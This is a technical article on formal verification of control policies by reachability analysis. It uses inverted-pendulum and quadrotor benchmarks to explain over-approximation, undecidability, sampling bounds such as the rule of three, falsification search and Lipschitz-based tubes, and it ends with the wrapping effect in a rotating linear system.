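# Verifying control policies over continuous states: the limits of sampling and the approximation of reachable sets

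## Controllers, starting states and reachable sets

Reachability analysis, a branch of formal verification, computes which states a dynamical system can enter from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to check that a machine under automatic control, such as a drone, a car or an insulin pump, stays out of dangerous conditions from every state in that set, including those nobody has simulated. It grew out of model checking, which computer scientists developed in the early 1980s to prove digital systems correct by automatically exploring their discrete states. In the 1990s others extended the approach to systems whose states vary continuously, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard recount in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021). Much recent work concerns neural network controllers, because it is hard to tell from a network's weights how it will act in an unfamiliar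 state.

### The closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles, that fixes how it evolves under given inputs. Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe its motion by a differential equation:

x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, x'(t) is its rate of change, and u(t) is the action applied to the plant. A controller, or control policy, is a rule π that maps the state to an action, u = π(x). The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the action changes the state and the new state determines the next action.

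An inverted pendulum is one of the twelve test problems that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues describe in their *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), the record of a yearly comparison of verification tools. A ball of mass m sits at the end of a massless beam of length L, a torque T turns the beam, and θ is the beam's angle from the upright. With friction coefficient c and gravity g, the motion obeys

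θ'' = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ') / (mL²)

The benchmark sets m = L = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0, which reduces the equation to θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T. The state is the pair (θ, θ'), angle and angular velocity. The first term is the effect of gravity, which pulls the beam further from upright. At an angle of one radian, the controller needs a torque of about −0.21 to cancel that pull. According to JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, a worked example in the documentation of an open-source verification tool, the controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons each. Every hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise.

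This digital controller reads the state every 0.05 time units, computes a torque, and holds that torque constant until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold or zero-order hold. Between readings, the plant therefore moves under a torque computed from an earlier state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) models the hold by adding the action to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero, and resetting that variable at each reading.

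Whether a controller meets its requirement can depend on the choice of scheme. In the 2026 comparison, three tools proved that the pendulum meets its requirement under sample-and-hold. A fourth, immrax, found a trajectory that breaks the requirement, but it supports only continuous feedback, in which the torque follows the state at every instant. Both results can be right, since they concern different closed loops. Such a proof covers the engineer's model, so its value for the real machine depends on how well the model fits.

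### What a safety claim covers

The initial set, X₀, contains all the starting states for which an engineer claims safety. For the pendulum, it is the rectangle with θ between 1 and 1.175 and θ' between 0 and 0.2, so the beam starts between 57 and 67 degrees from upright, either at rest or falling further away. The unsafe set, U, contains the states that violate a requirement. For the pendulum, θ must stay between 0 and 1 at every time from 0.5 to 1, so the unsafe set changes with time. No state is unsafe before time 0.5, and from then on every state with θ below 0 or above 1 is unsafe. *Closing the Loop* (2026) formally defines such systems with a separate unsafe set for each time step.

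Many plants are also subject to disturbances, influences that the controller does not choose. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan) gives the example of an automated insulin pump, where the patient's meals and glucose sensor error affect the outcome. The usual model lets the disturbance w(t) take any value in a bounded set W and assigns no probabilities to those values.

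A trajectory is the path of states that the system follows from one starting state x₀ under one disturbance signal w. If ξ(t, x₀, w) denotes the state on that path at time t, the reachable set at time t is

Reach(t) = { ξ(t, x₀, w) : x₀ in X₀, and w(s) in W for all s from 0 to t }

The reachable set over an interval is the union of these sets over all times in it. The distinction matters for the pendulum because a check at the sampling instants alone could miss a beam that swings past one radian and back between two readings.

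The safety claim is that for every starting state x₀ in X₀, every disturbance w with values in W, and every time t up to the horizon T, the state ξ(t, x₀, w) lies outside the unsafe set. One starting state, one disturbance and one time at which the state is unsafe are enough to disprove the claim. Searching for such a trajectory is called falsification. A finite number of safe runs cannot prove the claim, because X₀ contains infinitely many states and nearly all of them remain untested.

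How badly a sample can mislead depends on the system. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated 5,000 random trajectories of a system with four operating modes, and only 6 entered one particular mode. If 6 in 5,000 is the true rate, 500 random runs would miss that mode more than half the time. They also report a more realistic system in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

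Finite samples can support a proof when something more is known about the system. In a monotone system, where an ordering between two starting states persists for all time, two simulations from opposite corners of a box bound every trajectory that starts inside it. A known limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate also helps, because each simulation then bounds the trajectories that start near it. Another option is to use samples for a goal other than proof. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification from two tasks that assume a probability model of the disturbances: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Such an estimate can be valuable for certification, but it does not rule out starting states that lead to failure.

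### Verified, falsified, unknown

Tools can seldom compute a reachable set exactly, so they compute approximations that err in a known direction. An over-approximation is guaranteed to contain the reachable set, while an under-approximation is guaranteed to lie inside it. If an over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one, and the tool can report "verified". A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, given its model of the system.

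If the over-approximation instead touches the unsafe set, the overlap may contain states that the system can reach, or it may consist entirely of the excess that the approximation added. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pendulum's true angles at time 0.5 run from 0.90 to 0.99, and a tool encloses them in the interval from 0.88 to 1.01. The system is safe at that moment, but the enclosure crosses the limit of 1. If the true angles had run up to 1.005, the tool could have returned the same interval. The overlap therefore doesn't establish whether the system is safe, and the tool should report "unknown".

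A reachability tool proved that one version of an insulin controller keeps a patient's blood glucose below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours, but could not prove this for another version. That failure alone does not show that the second version is dangerous. The 2026 comparison has a similar result for a quadrotor. Simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove it. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified the same problem. An "unknown" result means that the computation was inconclusive, and a tighter computation can resolve it.

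A tool can report "falsified" only if it has found a real trajectory that violates the specification. A simulation rounds numbers and advances in finite time steps, so a run that appears to barely cross the limit may not actually cross it. When CORA finds a violating run, it repeats the run with set computations that account for the numerical error. JuliaReach also uses set computations in a variant of the pendulum problem where the initial angle may be as large as 1.2. It starts from the single state (1.2, 0.2), the top corner of the enlarged rectangle, and encloses the trajectory in small sets. Shortly after time 0.5, the whole of one set, not just part of it, lies above one radian, which proves the violation.

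Every pendulum start with an angle up to 1.175 is safe, so any failing starts in the enlarged rectangle lie in the strip between 1.175 and 1.2, an eighth of its area. The refutation took about 0.3 seconds in JuliaReach's example. The proof took about 8 seconds, and the tool first had to divide the initial set into twelve smaller boxes and enclose the trajectories from each.

### Polytopes and distances between sets

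A computer needs a finite description of each set it handles. Most commonly used shapes are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A polytope is a bounded convex shape with flat faces, called facets. The two standard ways to describe one are a list of linear inequalities, one per facet, and a list of corners whose convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them all, is the polytope. For example, the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) is also the set of points with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1.

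Each description makes some operations easy and others hard. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a tutorial, points out that testing whether a point belongs to the set is simple with inequalities, whereas with corners it requires solving a system of equations. A linear map is easy to apply with corners, by mapping each one and taking the convex hull of the results. Converting between the two forms can take exponential time, because a set with few facets can have many corners. A box has four facets and four corners in two dimensions, but 24 facets and 4,096 corners in twelve, the dimension of the quadrotor's state.

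The Minkowski sum of two sets P and Q contains every sum of a point from P and a point from Q. Adding the unit square, with corners (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), to the line segment from (0,0) to (1,1) gives a hexagon with corners (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (2,2), (1,2) and (0,1). This is the region the square sweeps out as it slides along the segment. Reachability tools use this operation constantly, because if the system may be anywhere in P and a disturbance may then shift it by any vector in Q, it may end up anywhere in the sum. The hexagon has two more corners than the square, and repeated sums can make a set's description too large to manage. This is one reason zonotopes, polytopes that are themselves sums of line segments, are popular.

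The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets are, and hence how loose an approximation is. It is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. For example, suppose the true reachable set is the unit square and its over-approximation is the rectangle with x from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 5. Every point of the square lies in the rectangle, so the square contributes zero. The rectangle's farthest point from the square is its corner (4,5), which is 5 away from the square's nearest point, (1,1), so the Hausdorff distance is 5. If an over-approximation lies within Hausdorff distance ε of the reachable set, and the reachable set is more than ε away from every unsafe state, the verification must succeed.

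Polytopes cannot match every reachable set exactly. Linear dynamics turn a polytope into another polytope at each instant, but nonlinear dynamics like the pendulum's generally bend it into a non-convex shape.

### Why tools approximate

For many kinds of system, whether an unsafe state is reachable is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in finite time for every system of that kind. The classic results concern hybrid systems, which switch between modes of continuous motion, as a car does between gears. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, whose work Chen and Sankaranarayanan summarise, divided the state space into convex regions and let the state move at a fixed velocity within each one. Even in these systems, reachability is undecidable with three or more variables. It can also be undecidable for nonlinear systems that never switch modes.

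The same difficulty arises for neural-network controllers with an even simpler plant. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann study a plant whose next state is just the controller's output. Their proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs that can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann store the current line number and the two counters as a state of three numbers, and construct a ReLU network with six hidden layers that carries out one instruction per pass. The closed loop then runs the program and reaches the target state exactly when the program stops.

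The initial set in this construction is a single point, so one simulation would cover every starting state. The problem is still undecidable because there is no general way to know how long to run the simulation. The theorem rules out a universal procedure for an unlimited number of steps. It does not rule out proofs about particular controllers or the verification of requirements with a deadline. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that, for a class of plants that includes linear maps with switching, an algorithm can check one step, then two, and so on, eventually finding any violation that exists but never halting if there is none.

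Reachability can remain undecidable even when time is bounded. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) examines rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change lies within fixed bounds. For these automata, reachability within a fixed time is decidable if all rates are non-negative, but undecidable if negative rates are also allowed.

Even where an algorithm exists, it may take too long. The simplest relevant problem, which involves no plant or feedback loop, is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Sälzer and Lange, in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), repaired gaps in the original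 proof by Katz and colleagues and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

Their proof also shows that the difficulty lies in the number of activity patterns, the combinations of active and inactive ReLU neurons. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is an ordinary linear function, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, settles the question quickly. The pendulum's controller has 50 ReLU neurons and therefore 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns, about 10¹⁵, though most of them never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the number of linear pieces that grows as n^(hd), for h hidden layers of at most n neurons and d inputs. For the pendulum that is 25⁴, or roughly 400,000 up to a constant factor, which a computer can enumerate. For a ReLU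 network with twelve inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same formula gives about 10⁶⁵. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about complexity, no method can do essentially better than such enumeration in the worst case. The problem also becomes hard as depth grows, even with a single input.

Depth matters for closed loops because several control steps can be equivalent to one pass through a deeper network. *BernBRS* (2026) combines the steps exactly for Bernstein networks and a plant whose next state is a linear function of state and action plus a constant. Extra neurons carry the state from layer to layer, and each control step adds the controller's hidden layers plus one, so twenty steps with a controller that has two hidden layers would make a network of 60 layers. A longer horizon therefore makes verification harder even when the controller is small.

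These worst-case results do not show that the networks engineers actually train are hard to verify. Still, the hard cases do not all depend on precise weights that a little noise would disrupt. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no exact method runs in polynomial time on average over small Gaussian noise for every underlying network. The theorem leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify, which has to be learned from experience with real problems.

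*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) relaxes the question itself by letting an algorithm answer either "safe" or "unsafe under some perturbation of size at most δ". The perturbation loosens the formulas that describe the system, so that a ball, for example, may bounce when its height is within δ of zero instead of exactly at zero. With that tolerance, reachability over a bounded time and a bounded number of switches becomes decidable for a wide range of nonlinear hybrid systems. A "safe" answer is still a full proof. If a system is safe but a perturbation of size at most δ would make it unsafe, the algorithm may return either answer.

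## A drone simulated from sampled starting states: what the runs can prove

The quadrotor benchmark in the 2026 comparison is a four-rotor drone whose state has twelve numbers, three each for position, velocity, angle (roll, pitch and yaw) and rate of rotation. A neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates the thrust and torques every 0.1 seconds. Within a horizon of five seconds, the controller must bring the drone to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. Sasaki and colleagues let the three positions and three velocities each start anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, and set the angles and rotation rates to zero. The initial set is therefore a six-dimensional cube with sides of 0.8.

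Simulating one flight takes little computation, and CORA begins most benchmarks with a batch of random runs, which may expose a violation before the tool attempts a proof. If every run is safe, the conclusions an engineer can draw depend on how the starting points were chosen and what else the engineer knows about the system.

### Covering the cube with a grid

At a spacing of 0.1, each of the six ranges holds nine values, so the grid has 9⁶ = 531,441 points. If simulating one flight takes a millisecond, the whole grid takes about nine minutes. At a spacing of 0.01, each range holds 81 values, and the 81⁶ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹¹ runs take about nine years. A thousand processors would finish them in a little over three days, but at a spacing of 0.001 they would need more than 8,000 years. If all twelve state variables varied over nine values each, the grid would need 9¹² runs, as many as the six-variable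 grid needs at a spacing of 0.01.

Knowing the equations can sometimes shrink the grid. Position doesn't appear on the right-hand side of any of the quadrotor's equations of motion, so it affects the flight only through the controller. If the controller ignored the north and east positions, drones starting at different points on the map would fly the same path, shifted horizontally, and 9⁴ = 6,561 runs would cover the same cases as 531,441. The grid can't be reduced this way when the controller is a network that takes the full state as its input.

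A grid leaves gaps at any spacing. At a spacing of 0.1, the centre of each grid cell differs from the nearest tested states by 0.05 in every coordinate, and the runs alone do not exclude a failure there. A computer can represent only finitely many starting states, but there are too many to test. With 2³² evenly spaced values in each of six ranges, there are 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. CORA proved the requirement for the whole cube in 33 seconds by computing with sets.

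### Random starts and the rule of three

Random sampling bounds the probability of failure instead of trying to cover the cube. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn starting state leads to a failure. The probability that N independent runs are all safe is

(1 − p)^N

Suppose the engineer wants at most a small probability δ of seeing N safe runs when the failure probability is p or higher. The requirement is (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

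N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

when p is small. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. After N runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 safe runs bound the failure probability at 0.001.

The 95% confidence level means that if engineers applied the rule to many controllers whose failure probability was above 3/N, they would wrongly pass at most one in twenty of them. A controller that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that chance also depends on how common bad controllers were before testing.

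The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so 531,441 random runs, as many as the coarse grid has points, would bound p at about 6 × 10⁻⁶ in six dimensions or six hundred. But in six dimensions, even a failure region of noticeable width can have a tiny probability. Suppose the failing starting states fill a cube 0.008 wide, which is 1% of the full range in each dimension. Under uniform sampling, a run starts inside it with probability 0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹². The engineer needs about 3 × 10¹² runs for a 95% chance of hitting it, which would take 95 years at a millisecond per run. A grid with a spacing of 0.008 is certain to hit it and needs about a third as many runs.

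The comparison reverses if the failure depends on only one number. Suppose the drone fails whenever its initial vertical velocity lies in a band 0.008 wide, whatever the other five values are. The failure probability is then 1%, and 300 random runs have a 95% chance of finding a failure. The grid with a spacing of 0.1 contains only nine vertical velocities. If the band lies between two of them, none of the 531,441 grid runs fails.

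In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as one run. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. This is a lower bound, since real fleets will have some fatal crashes. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

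In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) names two predecessors of this argument in aerospace, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, from almost a quarter of a century earlier.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven nearly that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver. At the 2013 human fatality rate, driving that far would result in about three deaths on average. The mileage alone does not show that the fleet met the RAND condition, which allows no fatal crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers, which means that some still occur. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, whereas the RAND benchmark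 covers all kinds of driving across the country.

That last objection applies to every bound of this type, because the bound holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose 3,000 uniformly drawn quadrotor starts are all safe, so that p is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. In service, a steady wind might always put the drone in the same corner of the cube, where each of the six values lies in one particular half of its range. That corner holds 1/64 of the volume. If all the failing starts lie there, the failure probability in service can be 64 times higher, up to 6.4%.

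The bound is enough when the samples come from the conditions of actual use and the operator can accept a small failure rate. The acceptable rate depends on the number of flights. At a failure probability of one in a million per flight, an operator making a thousand flights a year averages one failure every thousand years, and a fleet making a million flights a day averages one a day. The bound is not enough if an attacker can choose the starting state, since the attacker will choose one that fails.

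The engineer also needs to sample new starting states after changing the controller. If they fix each failure and rerun the same starting states, they will eventually see N safe runs, but the formula will no longer apply because the controller now depends on those states.

### Searching for failures

Falsification tools make better use of each run by measuring how close it came to failing. For the quadrotor, if h is the altitude at the end of the flight, a natural measure is the margin

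m(x₀) = min(h − 0.94, 1.06 − h)

The margin is positive when the final altitude is inside the required band and negative when it is outside. Any start with a negative margin is a counterexample, so the tool can treat falsification as an optimisation problem and search the initial set for the start with the lowest margin, using only the simulator. A run that ends at an altitude of 1.05 has a margin of 0.01, and the tool will try more starts near that run's start before it returns to one whose run ended at 1.00.

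In favourable cases, guided search needs far fewer runs than random sampling. Suppose the margin is a sum of six terms, one for each starting value, and each term falls steadily to a single lowest point and then rises. A standard line search can narrow one value to a thousandth of its range in 16 runs, so 96 runs locate the lowest margin in all six dimensions. If the small cube of failing starts described earlier surrounds that lowest point, these 96 runs replace 3 × 10¹² random ones.

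The measure of closeness can come from an attempted safety proof instead of a simple distance. Ratschan and Smaus (2009) alternate between trying to prove a system safe and trying to find a counterexample. The proof attempts build a simplified abstraction of the system, and the search for a counterexample uses it to estimate whether a simulation is approaching an unsafe state.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that the untried starts are safe. The margin may have several low points, and the search may settle at one where the margin is positive while a lower one exists elsewhere. The margin may also be nearly flat over most of the cube and drop sharply in one small region, so that runs outside the region don't help locate it. The rule of three does not apply here, because it assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an optimiser picks each start based on the previous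 runs.

Importance sampling combines directed search with a probability estimate. The engineer draws starts from a density q that favours suspicious regions, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by f/q, where f is the density of starts in actual use. The estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all runs i that fail

On average this gives the true probability, as long as q is positive wherever failures can occur. Suppose f is uniform and an earlier search has located the small failing cube within a larger box that spans a tenth of the range in each dimension, and so holds a millionth of the total volume. If half the runs start in the box and half anywhere in the initial set, each run hits the failing cube with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, and each hit counts as 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a failure. The product is 10⁻¹², the true probability. About six million runs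 give a 95% chance of at least one hit, which cuts the computing time from 95 years to 100 minutes.

In the same example, suppose there is a second failure region outside the box with probability 10⁻⁹, a thousand times that of the first. The three million runs that start anywhere in the cube would hit it 0.003 times on average, so the engineer would most likely miss it and report a failure probability near 10⁻¹², a thousand times too low. More runs would eventually correct the estimate, but the data would not show that they were needed.

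### From runs to a proof

Samples can support a proof if neighbouring trajectories separate at a limited rate. Suppose the closed loop follows x' = f(x), and that L is a Lipschitz constant for f, so that for any two states x and z

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x − z‖

Let d(t) be the distance at time t between the trajectories that start at x₀ and z₀. The difference between the trajectories equals the initial difference plus the accumulated difference in their rates of change:

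x(t) − z(t) = x₀ − z₀ + ∫₀ᵗ [f(x(s)) − f(z(s))] ds

Taking norms and applying the Lipschitz condition inside the integral gives

d(t) ≤ d(0) + L ∫₀ᵗ d(s) ds

If this held with equality, d would grow at the rate L·d, like money at compound interest, and would equal d(0)e^(Lt). Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, confirms that d can never exceed that value:

d(t) ≤ e^(Lt) d(0)

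At time t, every trajectory that starts within a distance ε of x₀ therefore lies within e^(Lt)ε of the one simulated from x₀. If the balls of radius ε around the sampled starting states cover the initial set, then tubes of radius e^(Lt)ε around the simulated trajectories together over-approximate the reachable set.

The quadrotor's controller holds each action for 0.1 seconds, so the derivation has to allow for two drones holding different actions. Suppose L now bounds the effect of the state on f at a fixed action, B bounds the effect of the action, and the controller's output changes by at most K times the change in state. Over one control period of length h, the distance then grows by at most a factor of

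e^(Lh) + (BK/L)(e^(Lh) − 1)

The five-second horizon has 50 such periods, and the bound multiplies the factor by itself 50 times.

Such a proof would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ runs for continuous feedback with L = 1 and a horizon of t = 5, values chosen purely for illustration. Distances are in the maximum norm, the largest difference in any one coordinate, which makes each ball a cube. Since e⁵ is about 148, a final accuracy of 0.1 requires an initial radius of 0.1/148, or about 0.00067. Each run then covers a cube 0.00135 wide, so spanning a range of 0.8 in each of the six coordinates takes 594⁶ runs. At a millisecond each, they would take more than a million years. Rearranging the starting points would not reduce this number, because a regular grid of cube centres already gives the best possible coverage in this norm.

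Even that accuracy would be too coarse for the quadrotor's requirement, because a tube of radius 0.1 is 0.2 wide and the altitude band is only 0.12 wide. To fit inside the band, a tube needs a radius of at most 0.06, which raises the count to about 9 × 10¹⁷.

L = 1 is also far too low for this drone. The equation for its forward acceleration contains the term −9.81 sin x₈, where x₈ is the pitch angle. Near level flight, a small difference in pitch causes a difference in acceleration 9.81 times as large, so L is at least 9.81 in the maximum norm. Over five seconds, e^(Lt) exceeds 10²¹, and an accuracy of 0.1 would take more than 10¹³¹ runs.

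### Tighter bounds on divergence

The bound is pessimistic because L measures how much the rates of change can differ, whether the difference pushes trajectories apart or pulls them together. If six variables each obey x' = −x, then L = 1 and the bound allows distances to grow 148-fold over five time units, but the true distances shrink by the same factor. A single run from the centre of the initial cube, which is at most 0.4 from every other start, would therefore approximate every final state to within 0.0027, while the general bound requires 4 × 10¹⁶ runs to guarantee an accuracy of 0.1.

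Donzé and Maler (2007), in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, estimated the spread separately for each simulated trajectory. Their method computes a sensitivity matrix s(t), whose entries give the effect of a small change in each starting value on each state at time t. The matrix begins as the identity and obeys the linear equation

s'(t) = J(t) s(t)

where J(t) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, evaluated along the trajectory. Standard numerical solvers can compute s alongside the simulation itself. Starts within ε of the simulated one then stay within about ‖s(t)‖ε of it.

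Their algorithm first simulates from the centre of the initial set. If the trajectory is unsafe, it stops with a counterexample. If the tube around the trajectory touches the unsafe set but the trajectory does not, it divides the initial cube in half along each dimension and simulates from the centre of each piece. After that, it divides only the pieces that remain uncertain. This matters in six dimensions, where every division makes 64 pieces. The algorithm stops and returns "uncertain" once all the tubes are narrower than a preset tolerance δ and some still touch the unsafe set.

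Donzé and Maler tested the algorithm on an affine system, one whose rates of change are a linear function of the state plus a term that depends only on time. The system had 50 state variables, two of which could vary in their starting values, and was unsafe if the first variable passed a threshold. With the threshold at 2.6, one run was enough to prove safety. With the threshold at 2.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm returned "uncertain" after 25 runs. With the tolerance reduced to 0.01, it found a real violation after 63 runs. It needed few runs partly because each division of a two-dimensional square of starting values makes only four pieces, however many state variables the system has.

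For affine systems the sensitivity estimate is exact, so these tubes can support a proof. For nonlinear systems it omits an error that grows with ε², and a proof needs a guaranteed bound on that error. For example, a simulation of x' = x² that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.2 at time 5. The sensitivity there is 4, so for starts within ε = 0.05 of the simulated one, the tube runs from 0 to 0.4. But the start at 0.15 reaches 0.6, which is outside the tube. With ε = 0.005, the estimated radius is 0.020 and the true one is 0.021, so the tube is still too small.

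A discrepancy function supplies such a guarantee. It takes the initial distance between two trajectories and the elapsed time, and returns an upper bound on their distance at that time. This bound must shrink to zero as the initial distance does. *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures* (Fan, 2016) describes how tools such as C2E2, from the University of Illinois, can use it. The tool simulates from a set of starting states, each representing a small ball of states around it. It widens each trajectory into a tube using the discrepancy function, checks the tubes against the unsafe set, and repeats with smaller balls wherever the result is inconclusive. Its simulator encloses each trajectory in small boxes to account for numerical error. The procedure is sound, and it always finishes if the system is safe by some margin or if some trajectory clearly enters the unsafe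 set.

The function in Fan's work has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, e^(ct)d(0), but its rate c comes from the matrix measure of the Jacobian J and can be negative. In the Euclidean norm, the matrix measure is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. For the system x' = −x, it is −1, and the bound gives the true rate of convergence.

The choice of norm can change the rate. Fan, Kapinski and colleagues (2016), in *Locally Optimal Reach Set Over-approximation for Nonlinear Systems*, give the example

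x₁' = 3x₂,  x₂' = −x₁

Its trajectories circle the origin on ellipses, and two of them never move far apart relative to their initial distance. The Euclidean norm still gives c = 1, because the distance grows during parts of the cycle. If distance is measured as √(x₁² + 3x₂²) instead, it stays constant, and c = 0. The ball around each simulated state is then an ellipse with the same proportions as the orbits.

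For a nonlinear system the Jacobian changes from state to state, so the best norm may change too. The algorithm of Fan and colleagues divides time into short intervals, encloses the states the system might visit during each one, and bounds every entry of the Jacobian over those states. It then uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to look for the ellipsoid that gives the lowest rate. In one two-variable example this improved the bound from e^(1.0178t), which allows trajectories to diverge, to e^(−0.3t), which proves that they converge. The number of matrices the algorithm must check doubles with each Jacobian entry that varies. A faster version checks only the central matrix and adds an allowance for the rest, but in the same example it gives e^(0.3081t), which doesn't prove convergence.

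For the quadrotor, a suitable norm would have to treat the coordinates very differently. A controller that meets the requirement must bring altitudes that start up to 0.8 apart to within 0.12 of each other, so trajectories converge in altitude. The requirement does not impose this on the north and east positions, and drones that start with different horizontal velocities may drift apart.

Fan and colleagues compared their algorithm with Flow*, an established tool that propagates sets, on eleven systems, none of which had a neural network controller. The largest was a linear model of a helicopter with 28 states and a horizon of 30 seconds. Their algorithm enclosed all the trajectories in 4.3 seconds using one simulation, and its final set had 0.55 times the volume of the initial set. Flow* took 288 seconds, and its final set had 6 × 10³⁹ times the initial volume. Averaged over the 28 dimensions,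 Flow*'s set became about 26 times wider, while theirs became 2% narrower. An earlier algorithm that used the Euclidean norm finished in 0.17 seconds, but its set became about 180 times wider.

The helicopter suits the method unusually well because its model is linear, so the Jacobian is the same everywhere and one ellipsoid shape works for the whole flight. On a seven-variable model of a molecular oscillator, Flow* produced a tighter result, with a final volume 0.88 times the initial one, compared with 6.44 times for the method. But Flow* took 355 seconds, and the method took 7.

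When the Jacobian varies along the trajectory, the algorithm may have to change the shape of its ellipsoid between intervals. The new ellipsoid must contain all of the old one, including states that no trajectory reaches, and it adds more such states around the edges. These unreachable states all become part of the starting set for the next interval. The excess shrinks over time in systems whose trajectories converge, but it can build up in other nonlinear systems. Fan and colleagues consider this buildup unavoidable for algorithms that compute their bounds as they go.

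## A rotating box: how error accumulates in linear systems and how to stop it

Error can build up from step to step even when the dynamics are linear and no two trajectories ever move apart. A mass on a frictionless spring is one of the simplest cases. In suitable units, its position x₁ and velocity x₂ obey

x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −x₁

The quantity x₁² + x₂² stays constant, so each state circles the origin, and every state completes a revolution in the same time, 2π. A set of starting states therefore rotates without changing size or shape, and returns to where it started after one revolution.

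### One revolution in upright boxes

Suppose a tool stores every set as an upright box, with one interval for position and one for velocity. The initial set is a square of half-width r. Its centre moves along a circle that the tool can compute exactly, so only the shape matters, and the calculation can place the centre at the origin. When the plane turns clockwise by an angle θ, the corner (r, r) moves to

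(r(cos θ + sin θ), r(cos θ − sin θ))

For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, this is the rightmost point of the turned square. By symmetry, the smallest upright box around the turned square has half-width r(cos θ + sin θ) in both directions. It contains four triangles that no trajectory enters, but the next step starts from the whole box and rotates the triangles too. After n steps of 2π/n each, the box is wider than the original square by the factor

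(cos(2π/n) + sin(2π/n))ⁿ

With 8 steps of 45 degrees, the factor is (√2)⁸ = 16. With 100 steps it is about 366, and as the steps shrink it approaches e^(2π), about 535. The true set ends as wide as it started, so all of this growth is error, which researchers call the wrapping effect.

Smaller steps make the answer worse here, unlike in an ordinary simulation, because each enclosure adds an error proportional to the step. For small angles, cos θ + sin θ is close to 1 + θ, so a full turn in n steps widens the box by a factor of about (1 + 2π/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(2π) as n grows. Larger steps widen the box less over the same angle. One enclosure after a 45-degree turn widens it by 41%, while two enclosures, one after each 22.5 degrees, widen it by 71% in total. Four steps of 90 degrees cause no growth, since the square lands exactly on itself, but a tool that checked only those four moments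 would miss everything in between. For the total error to vanish as steps shrink, the error per step has to shrink faster than the step.

The Lipschitz bound e^(Lt) also gives the factor e^(2π) for this system, since L = 1 in the maximum norm. In the limit of small steps, the repeated boxes are therefore no tighter than the crude tube around a single simulation.

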